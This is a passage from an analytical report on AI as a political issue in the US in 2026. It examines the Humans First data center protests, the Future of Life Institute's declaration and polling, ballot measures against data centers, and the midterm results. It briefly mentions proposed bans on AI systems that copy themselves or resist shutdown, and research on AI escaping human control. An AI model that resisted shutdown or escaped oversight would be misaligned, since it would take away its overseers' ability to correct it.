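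The letter's request was not granted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even officials who favored testing had backed away from the idea of government approval. Trump issued an executive order on June 2, but at the end of July an advocacy group was still asking him to follow it with "a clear rules-based process" for assessing the risks of advanced AI (ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026)). In September the White House settled for voluntary commitments. The letter may have added to the pressure for these commitments, but the administration had been considering stronger oversight before the letter appeared.

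### The data center protests

In June, Humans First turned to data centers and announced a national day of protest for July 18, at first with rallies in at least 13 places (Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026)). On the day, there were 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). Texas had the most, with 18.

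Humans First had no total headcount to offer, though its spokesman said the group was thrilled with the turnout. Local organizers told Reuters that attendance was lower than expected in some rural areas and in big cities such as Atlanta. One critic went to see for himself. Steidler, in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, drove nearly an hour to a protest in West Virginia and found a small, polite group, nearly all of them senior citizens. He wants more data centers, but his count is in line with the others:

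| Protest | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, Georgia | About 12 | Reuters |
| Tyler, Texas | About 12 | Reuters |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12 to 15 | Steidler |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | More than 30, or more than 40 | Transformer and Spitfire News |
| Imperial County, California | About 50 | Reuters |

These five protests averaged about 25 people. If they were typical, roughly 3,500 people took part nationwide, but that estimate could be far off because the five sites are not a random sample and one large rally elsewhere would raise it. Still, a group launched only four months earlier had its name on events in most of the country, which AI safety advocates had never managed alone. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said her group's protests are often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting" (Transformer's *Will AI safety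 become a mass movement?*).

The protests did little for the cause that Humans First's founders cared about most. Kremer told Reuters that she did not support moratoriums. The organizers wanted developers to be open about their plans, protect local resources, create well-paid union jobs and keep their promises. A company could do all of that and still use the data center to train the most advanced AI. *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, which appears to be a preview copy of the group's data center page, also rejects a national moratorium. It lists seven risks of AI, starting with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with existential risk. But Kremer was still raising AI safety with members of Congress in late July.

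In August the group announced a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour modeled on the Tea Party's. Kremer argued that technology companies were making local communities pay for their infrastructure (Parks (2026), *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*). The tour began in September and went through states with close midterm races, which troubled Republican candidates who did not want to contradict Trump. Kremer was a member of the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body (Talcott (2026), *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*). One stop was in Lincoln, Illinois (Raju (2026), *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*), but there seem to be no crowd figures for the whole tour.

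There are fewer reports on the group after that. In early October, *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, covered the founding of Humans First and a protest by Trump supporters outside data centers and company headquarters. There seem to be no reports of what the group did in November. That month, Hawley called for a federal moratorium, which was more than Humans First had asked for in the summer.

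### Is Humans First a front?

Some conservatives call Humans First astroturf, a campaign that rich donors have disguised as a spontaneous movement. Jordan Schachtel makes this case at the greatest length in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He argues that effective altruists knew conservatives distrusted them and built a group with populist branding to sell AI regulation to the right.

Schachtel notes that the people who incorporated Humans First worked for the Center for AI Safety and that the group's website did not mention them. He writes that before the April change, almost everyone on the group's Instagram account worked for an organization aligned with effective altruism. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Berrien adds in *Fake MAGA?* that Humans First used Action Network, an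 organizing platform for progressive causes, and that one of its organizers came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump.

Kremer replied in the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the center for several years, and that the group was already separate from the center when she joined.

Her reply is only partly convincing. Steinhauser says that the center's own people were looking for a conservative leader when he suggested her, so the two organizations can't have been very separate then. Kremer also told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the center's loan, and would not say how large it was. The group may never have received money directly from Moskovitz, but it started with money from an organization his foundation had supported. Nobody has published a list of its other donors.

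The accusation of secrecy is weaker, because an organizer told a Spitfire News reporter who asked about funding in March that the center had incubated the group. Schachtel also claims that the real aim is to censor what AI systems can say, but the reported demands of the May letter concern weapons, infrastructure and financial markets, not speech. The group would also be a poor front for effective altruists' fear of extinction, since it now ranks that fear last.

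The people making and reporting these claims have interests too. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, and Transformer counts him among the "accelerationists", who want few limits on AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But the two accounts agree on who founded Humans First, so the first half of the charge is sound. AI safety professionals created the organization and then hired a populist to lead it, though that doesn't make the people at its protests fake.

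### Who was protesting in New Jersey?

The July 18 protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, is the best test because two reporters interviewed the crowd. CoreWeave was building a $1.8 billion data center complex in the town, which has fewer than 8,500 residents. People from the surrounding county had already formed a coalition against the project. More than 100 coalition members and neighbors had argued with the borough council at a meeting, more than twice as many people as either reporter counted at the protest.

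Renee Spaziani, who helped lead the protest, said she decided to take part after seeing a Facebook ad for the day of protest. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for one. On the day of the protest, a journalist told Spaziani about Kremer's role on January 6. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand, worried about the group's conservative ties, but the people Transformer interviewed at the protest seemed to know Humans First only by name. One 22-year-old told Spitfire News that she had discovered the project when noisy construction began about 200 feet from her house.

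Humans First gave the existing opposition a date and some national attention, which helped a coalition that had trouble getting journalists to reply. But Humans First can't really count these people as its own supporters, because they wanted the data center stopped and would presumably keep fighting CoreWeave if the group disappeared.

Tyler, Texas, may have been different. Eva Cardona, who organized the protest there, had never been an activist before and told Reuters that she was alarmed by the rapid growth of unregulated AI. The national event may have given her a reason to start, though only about a dozen people came to her protest. To tell which pattern was more common, we would need to know how many of the 142 places had a local group before June and how many new groups, if any, were still meeting in the fall, but nobody seems to have counted.

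No one recorded the protesters' education, income or jobs, either. The Kenilworth crowd was diverse in age, race and language, and one woman said she used Microsoft's AI assistant at work, which suggests an office job. Some were angry about falling property values, a complaint typical of homeowners. The crowd was probably mixed by class, but calling the protest working-class would be a guess.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

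The Future of Life Institute tried to reach ordinary people through organizations they already belonged to. In early January 2026, it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in. Conservative academics and church leaders sat beside union officials and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president.

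The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, had noticed that companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. The institute had included people from the industry in its 2017 conference, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the resulting principles.

The participants worked on the text in several workshops and approved it point by point. Even the least popular position won the support of 94% of those in New Orleans. The institute had chosen the guests, and people who thought AI needed few rules had little reason to attend, so the agreement between left and right may partly reflect who was there.

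The institute published the declaration on March 4. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, counts 33 principles, which fall into five groups:

- human control of AI
- limits on concentrated power
- protection for human relationships and experience
- people's freedom to run their own lives
- holding AI companies responsible for harm

Most of the restrictions on advanced AI concern human control. One principle would prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. Others would require a way to shut powerful systems down quickly, ban systems designed to copy themselves or resist shutdown, and require an independent review before developers start work on highly autonomous systems. Together, these principles would restrict AI far more than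 anything the AFL-CIO has asked for in its own name.

Many of the other principles address everyday harms. They call for labels on AI-generated content, criminal penalties for executives whose products cause certain serious harms, and rules to stop companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Signers could therefore join out of concern for children or workers and accept the ban on superintelligence along with the rest. The declaration covers both, although AI safety advocates had long feared that everyday concerns would push the largest danger out of such an agreement. But a declaration doesn't need votes in Congress, where the broader demands have tended to drop out.

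### Leaders and members

Three labor organizations signed: the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The AFL-CIO did not, although the Future of Life Institute at first told reporters that it had. The Teamsters and the autoworkers' and electricians' unions are not on the list of organizations either. The unions that signed represent performers and teachers, and most schoolteachers have degrees.

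Among religious groups, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed the declaration. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, endorsed it as an individual. Faith leaders' requests can be much gentler than the declaration. In *Christianity in the Age of AI*, an open letter to Trump, the evangelical ministers Moore and Rodriguez say that America can lead the world in beneficial AI and ask for principles rooted in shared values. Johnnie Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders.

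The number of signers is weak evidence of popular support. The list of organizations has well over 200 entries, but these include a translator training center and many small companies, and several names appear twice.

A union president's signature matters more, because she can put staff and money behind a cause. Randi Weingarten of the AFT helped draft the declaration and told Nguyen that a coalition of unions, churches and conservatives could put more pressure on lawmakers than her union could alone. But neither the institute nor the unions seem to have published a vote or survey of members on the declaration. Members probably agree with much of it, since voters in the AFL-CIO's polls overwhelmingly wanted humans to make the final decisions at work. It is unknown whether members also want superintelligence banned, or would do anything about it.

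The alliance brought the institute at least one small success with a populist politician. Five days after publishing the declaration, the institute announced that DeSantis had told Florida agencies to work with it on training for crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These measures are useful but don't restrict anyone. There is no sign that the declaration itself has led to a law.

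### The poll behind the declaration

The institute commissioned an online poll of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20 to show that the public agreed with the people in the hotel. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% chose the institute's vision of AI and 10% chose the alternative. Among Trump voters, the split was 73% to 14%.

Respondents had to choose between two descriptions. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, society prevents concentration of power, children and privacy are strongly protected, and companies are held accountable for the harm they cause. In the second, AI advances quickly, the government avoids heavy rules, engineers provide most of the safety, and markets determine what works.

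The first description combines at least five popular ideas, so a person who cared only about children would choose it. The second barely mentions what people might gain from faster progress, such as new medicines, cheaper goods or a lead over China. A fairer test would have offered the best case for each side. Many other polls point the same way, so the large majority is probably real, but the 70-point margin is partly due to the wording.

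The question on superintelligence is more informative because it covers a single policy. 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until it is shown to be safe, and 9% disagreed. But the question mentioned no downside to a prohibition, and agreeing with a survey statement takes no effort. The published summary also includes no question on retraining or on notice before layoffs, two of the policies working-class voters liked best in the Working Families Power poll.

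The institute broke down its main results by presidential vote but not by education or income. It had the data to break them down by education, since it used education to weight the sample. The stated margin of error, 4.7 points, is what a simple random sample of about 435 people would have. A sample that size is large enough to show whether most people without degrees shared the majority view, though not to detect a small difference between them and graduates.

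### Advertisements, videos and a senator

In February the institute also began an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. It ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, where the institute said AI was already affecting the economy, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Those states have many voters without degrees, so the campaign may well have reached more working-class people than any protest. But the institute does not seem to have published figures on who saw the ads or whether they changed anyone's mind. As a charity, it could not tell viewers which candidates to support.

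Other groups paid people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

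These are by far the largest audiences any of the groups have reached, but views are a weak measure of support, since someone who watches for ten seconds may count the same as someone who later calls a senator. Even Hank Green, the SciShow star whom ControlAI paid, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The Inquirer gives no figures on viewers' class. Many of the chosen creators make science videos, which probably attract more graduates than average.

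The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in California for experienced creators, may reach a wider audience. Its dozen or so fellows included seven women, and they had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". She mainly discusses AI and jobs on TikTok, and about 70% of her audience are women.

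Sanders, who already has a large following, offered advocates a different route to a popular base. He appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a research group that studies how AI could escape human control. He met with Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026, before both his data center moratorium and his planned ban on superhuman AI.

The order of events doesn't prove that the researchers persuaded Sanders. He was already attacking AI companies over jobs in 2025 and would probably have continued. But a ban on superhuman AI doesn't directly help workers whose jobs can be done by today's software, so that part of his program more likely came from people who fear losing control of AI. If so, a few conversations with a senator brought the advocates closer to the law they want than a year of town halls, protests and advertising did. There is no evidence yet that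 his working-class supporters also want the ban.

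## Has AI skepticism changed how people vote?

On November 3, 2026, voters in dozens of American communities opposed data centers, mostly by huge margins. In the same election, very few voters said AI was the main reason they chose their candidate. Anger about data centers probably helped some Democrats, but prices and the unpopularity of Trump's party explain much more of their victory. There is no good evidence that AI moved working-class voters more than anyone else.

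### The local ballot measures

*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) counts 47 measures in 10 states, and the restrictive side won 46 of them. Both counts include 13 proposals to allow construction, so the six extra measures in Lundry's count seem to be restrictions that the other count left out. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, 73% of them for the restrictive side.

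| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about procedure that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
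| Financial conditions on a large data center | 1 | 87% |

These measures do very different things. Advisory votes aren't binding. A vote on a project can overturn a council's decision, as in Wilmington, Ohio, where about 80% of voters chose to strike down the rezoning of some 546 acres of rural land. They did so even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Voters in Conneaut and Defiance, also in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Hubbard banned all data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The 25-megawatt bans still allow small data centers but keep out the very large ones that AI companies want. None of the measures regulates AI itself, and a company that can't build in Defiance may be able to build in the next county.

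The restrictive side did much worse when the question was about procedure. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where just 430 people voted and about three quarters of them rejected a proposal to require a public hearing and an outside review before the city could approve large industrial projects. Sprigg Township, Ohio, had no zoning, and residents could get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant only by adopting it, but just 53% voted to do so. Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center when they can picture it. Some rural voters also dislike zoning, and five measures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

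No one seems to have published the results by income or education, or matched precinct results with census data, so the only evidence about class is where the votes took place. Granville, which has a private college, and Hubbard, a small city in the old steel region near Youngstown, both chose an outright ban. That hints at opposition across classes, but two towns are weak evidence, and the people who voted may not be typical of their towns.

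In the median contest, about 77% of voters chose to restrict data centers. If 57% of a town's voters had no degree, the same share as in the 2024 House elections, then at least about 60% of them must have voted for the restriction, even if every graduate did too. If everyone without a degree voted for it, nearly half the graduates must have joined them. So a majority of non-college voters in such a town opposed data centers, but we can't tell from the result whether they were more likely to do so than graduates.

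Party made little difference, at least in comparisons between places. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told a Newsweek webinar that in the areas that passed restrictions, there wasn't much of a gap between how Democrats and Republicans voted on them. But most of these areas were already arguing over data centers, and their voters were a tiny fraction of the national electorate.

### Why so few voters named AI

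After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote. AI came last, at one percent, its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a webinar. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

In other polls, far more people said the issue had mattered to them. Lundry compares three, by NBC News, the Associated Press (AP) and TrueDot. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll.

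| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Importance of AI and data centers in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, another 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | Importance of AI data centers | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot | The most important issue in the vote | 3% data centers |
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

In the first two polls, people rated each issue separately, so they could call every issue important, and many did. In the NBC poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, and 74% the war in Iran. In the last two polls, each voter had to choose one top issue. A person who opposed a data center because of her electricity bill would probably have picked the cost of living.

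TrueDot also tested how question wording affected answers. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but because the halves were randomly assigned, the 24-point gap comes from the questions. People are more likely to say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes it did.

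The 1% in Cygnal's poll is compatible with the landslides in the local votes because a ballot measure isolates one issue. Somebody in Piqua, Ohio, could vote to ban data centers and then choose a senator because of abortion, grocery prices or party loyalty. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes many people doing roughly this. Most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area (62%, by Lundry's figures from the same exit poll), yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

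An issue also can't decide a race if the candidates agree on it. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, promised a statewide data center moratorium and called Governor Josh Shapiro the "biggest data centre cheerleader in the nation" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). Shapiro had by then announced strict rules, but Garrity's proposal went further, and he still beat her easily. If large numbers of Pennsylvanians had been voting on data centers alone, the race should have been closer.

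### Cognetti in northeastern Pennsylvania

Paige Cognetti, the Democratic mayor of Scranton, ran for Congress in Pennsylvania's 8th District, a region of former coal and factory towns where the majority without four-year degrees is larger than it is nationally. One of her ads told voters that big companies had come before, taken what they wanted and left a mess. "Now it's data centers," she said.

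The ad connected data centers to the region's familiar history of industrial decline, so a voter could agree with all of it without having any opinion about AI. Pennsylvania lost much of its steel, clothing and furniture industries in the 1980s and 1990s, and unemployment in some areas rose to almost 20%.

Cognetti defeated Bresnahan, taking back a seat that Republicans had held for one term (Hedes, 2026, *Cognetti unseats Bresnahan for Monroe congressional seat*). The two candidates were still attacking each other over data centers in the final week of the campaign (Krawczeniuk, 2026, *Controversy over data centers bleeds into hotly contested NEPA congressional campaign*).

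But her opponent, Rob Bresnahan, had campaigned against stock trading by members of Congress and then made about 600 trades, which Cognetti used against him, according to Raw Story's *Dem flips Trump district blue* (2026). Associated Press' *Democrat Paige Cognetti wins election to U.S. House* (2026) describes her as an independent-minded Democrat who had fought corruption as mayor, and its short account of the race doesn't mention data centers. Corruption ranked first among important issues in the NBC exit poll, so it seems to explain her victory better than AI does.

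Brian Wrightson, a Democrat who had worked in information technology for 40 years, unseated a Republican state senator from Monroe County, in the same part of Pennsylvania. "My preference would be that I never saw a data center in Pennsylvania," he told the Altoona Mirror (*Data center disgust played big role in state Senate flip*, 2026). He called data centers the biggest issue in the region, and two other Democrats who beat Republican senators ranked them among the top issues in their districts. These candidates talked to thousands of voters, so their impressions are some evidence. But winners tend to credit the message they chose, and all three won in a year when Democrats were winning nearly everywhere.

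### Brown in Ohio and Hinojosa in Texas

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and beat him by about five points. Husted had sponsored a bill to make technology companies pay for the power equipment their data centers need, and Brown promised to make them pay the full cost of their electricity. Their stated policies were similar, but Brown questioned whose side Husted was on. Republicans took the attack seriously. In August, a memo from the party's Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

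By a rough calculation, data centers could have added three points to Brown's lead. This assumes that they were the top concern of 3% of Ohio voters, as in TrueDot's national poll, that those voters would otherwise have split evenly, and that Brown won all of them. He would have won without those three points. The true effect could be larger, because Ohio had 21 of the local measures and a campaign full of ads on the subject, and because an issue can sway people who don't rank it first. Voters also knew Brown well, because he had held the state's other Senate seat for 18 years.

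Ohio also shows that many people hold the opinion without voting on it. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Brown got a little over half the vote. If voters held about the same views as other Ohioans, roughly a quarter of the ban's supporters must have voted for someone else, even if every Brown voter wanted the ban.

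In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals for data centers and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had already frozen approvals pending an audit. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, took Abbott's change of position as a sign of growing public resistance, though he said he had not seen the governor's internal polling. But Democrats also won a Senate race in Texas, and a revolt of struggling voters against AI wouldn't explain all of their support there. Hopkins notes that their candidate, James Talarico, won by 12 points in Collin County, which is the richest in the state and normally votes Republican.

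### Other reasons Democrats won

Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, sees the local fights over data centers as an early sign of the national result. He works for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power. He compares the anger at data center developers to the anger at banks in 2008. But he also lists the ordinary reasons to expect a Democratic victory: high prices for groceries, housing and health care, the Iran war and its effect on gas prices, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. CBS News (2026) likewise attributes the Republican defeat mainly to the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024.

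The voting pattern favors those explanations. Hopkins describes the swing to Democrats as remarkably uniform across the map, including in college towns and farm country. If data centers had changed many votes, Democrats should have gained noticeably more where companies were planning to build them. Researchers could test this by comparing otherwise similar districts with and without a proposed project, but nobody seems to have done so.

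One class difference appeared among voters of color, where Democrats gained 13 points among those without degrees and 9 among those with degrees. Hopkins links the party's gains with these voters to Trump's economic, racial and immigration policies, not to AI.

Four researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers are related, because voters associated Republicans with an unpopular industry. Their evidence is an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. The survey measured opinion three months before the election, so it can't show that the association lost Republicans votes.

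A Hart Research poll released by the advocacy group Climate Power offers better evidence for their view (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Among voters in battleground districts, neither party had an advantage on data centers in August, but Democrats led on the issue by 21 points by Election Day. The campaign may have taught voters to link data centers with Republicans. But voters who have chosen a party also tend to prefer it on whatever issue a pollster raises, and Democrats were gaining generally.

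Data centers seem most likely to decide local races, where there are fewer issues and party often matters less. In Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000, voters turned out in unusually high numbers and voted out half the city council over its handling of a data center deal (E&E News' *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*). But in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where the region might get 40 to 70 new facilities, data centers were a prominent issue in the August 2026 primary for three council seats, and none of the top two finishers for each seat was expressly against them. Several candidates who favored a moratorium were eliminated, according to News From The States.

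### What the campaign groups spent

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that by late September they had given more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups tied to the industry. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and dark money groups don't disclose their donors.

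The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Its main rival, Public First, supports regulation and has Anthropic as a donor, so the contest was partly between AI companies that disagree about regulation.

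The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance records. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for and against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, though he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." He may well have lost because of industry money, but the district is one of the richest and best educated in the country, so his defeat is weak evidence about working-class voters.

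The industry groups were much more cautious in the fall. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, although its network had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Spending on safe seats can also be a sensible way to gain allies in Congress, since those candidates are almost certain to win.

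AI super PACs mostly lost the riskier races they entered. Their biggest general election bet failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Transformer also judged that pro-safety groups had done well overall. But most Republicans in close races lost that night, regardless of who paid for their ads, so the defeats don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. If many of Public First's candidates were Democrats, their wins may also reflect party rather than voters' views on AI.

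Candidates and parties spent far more on ads mentioning AI data centers than these groups spent. Climate Power, citing the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, puts the total at $311 million, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. Those totals presumably include the full price of ads that mention data centers only in passing. Still, politicians with private polls and limited money chose to raise the subject, which is some evidence that they thought it could win votes.

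### Are these votes for AI regulation?

Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centers would apply to any large, noisy building that uses a lot of water. In the TrueDot survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15% who named harms from AI, 15% who named strain on the power grid and 13% who named water use. OpenAI would presumably prefer complaints about bills to complaints about AI, but the Massachusetts researchers found something similar in open-ended answers. The environment came up in 28% of those answers and quality of life in 15%. One respondent worried about "draining our water reserves".

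Opposition to data centers also depends heavily on location. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters evenly split on data centers nationally, with 40% in favor and 40% opposed. Opposition rose to 52% for data centers in New Jersey and 65% for those in the voter's own town. Someone who wants to slow AI down should object to a distant data center almost as much as to a nearby one, but at least a quarter of New Jersey voters oppose data centers in their own town without opposing them nationally.

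These objections also predate chatbots. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution and to a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years. Residents with that experience see a data center as another source of pollution.

The focus groups suggest that views of AI still affect how people see data centers. Buchanan heard participants call them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the centers would be used to watch people or collect more of their data. When moderators explained that data centers run services such as Netflix and GPS, participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why more centers were needed. Persily thinks AI executives' warnings about lost jobs and long-standing distrust of technology companies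 contribute to this hostility, though he also considers the complaints about bills and water reasonable.

Mamo heard a vaguer worry from voters in his campaigns. "They weren’t really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI," he said. They felt that the world was speeding up and that they had less control over it. TrueDot's figures fit that account, since 28% of its respondents said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who said the data centers themselves had. In Michigan, Mamo also met young union members who were frightened about the careers they had just begun, particularly "working class young people". This is the clearest link between class and AI in these accounts of the campaign, but it comes from one adviser's conversations.

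The local votes were votes for limits on data centers, and they are weak evidence of demand for workplace rules or for testing advanced AI, because voters weren't asked about either. Cygnal's question about which industries to crack down on is closer to a measure of that demand, but respondents could take "crack down" to mean anything from higher electricity rates to a ban on new models. A legislator who made data centers pay for their own power would satisfy many of these voters without regulating AI. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose while expectations of AI hardly changed, which also suggests that opposing data centers is different from wanting AI regulated.

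Mamo also warned against turning the local results into a national ban, because some parts of the country want economic development and would welcome the investment. Harwood's voters may have felt that way. The towns that put a data center on the ballot were largely those where residents were already fighting one. Places that wanted the tax revenue had no reason to hold a vote, but a national moratorium would apply to them too.

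### What the new Congress might do

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and many groups are telling them what voters elected them to do. Climate Power wants Congress to make technology companies pay for the power plants and lines they need, require new data centers to run on new clean energy, and give communities a real say over projects. It also wants hearings on the tax breaks, pollution exemptions and public land that the Trump administration has offered the industry. These demands follow fairly closely from voters' complaints.

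Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told the Newsweek webinar that Congress should "go big" instead of starting with children and moving issue by issue. He called for product liability rules and a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. Persily thought liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk, and also suggested testing before deployment and mandatory incident reports.

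Mamo admitted that he didn't think anyone had "a robust policy response" yet on jobs, the subject that worries working-class voters most. He mentioned training and rules on AI-related layoffs. But a layoff rule is hard to enforce because an employer can blame weak sales, and officials would have to work out whether AI was the real reason.

Trump is the most obvious obstacle to legislation because he can veto any bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. He still champions data centers, although many Republicans have stopped doing so. PBS quotes him as saying that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance at a big data center, "I would absolutely want it, because the jobs are enormous". He conceded that data centers need "a little public relations help." The Senate's 60-vote threshold also remains, and Garofalo expects divided government to produce more investigations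 than laws.

Democrats may also have other priorities. When TrueDot asked voters what Washington should put first in 2027, 38% chose the economy, 27% grocery costs and 10% data centers. Only a month after the local landslides, the outgoing Congress made data centers easier to build, with the AFL-CIO's support, so legislators evidently did not take the results as a demand to stop construction.

States can act sooner. Democrats will hold most governorships for the first time in 16 years and control the whole legislative process in several more states. Climate Power counts at least 14 sitting Democratic governors who have acted or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, and nine newly elected ones who have promised similar steps. But the day after the election, when Shapiro listed what Pennsylvania's new Democratic majority would do quickly, he named the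 minimum wage, mass transit, housing, reproductive freedom and the rights of child abuse victims. The list reported by the Altoona Mirror did not include data centers, though three of the senators who had just given him that majority called them a leading issue.
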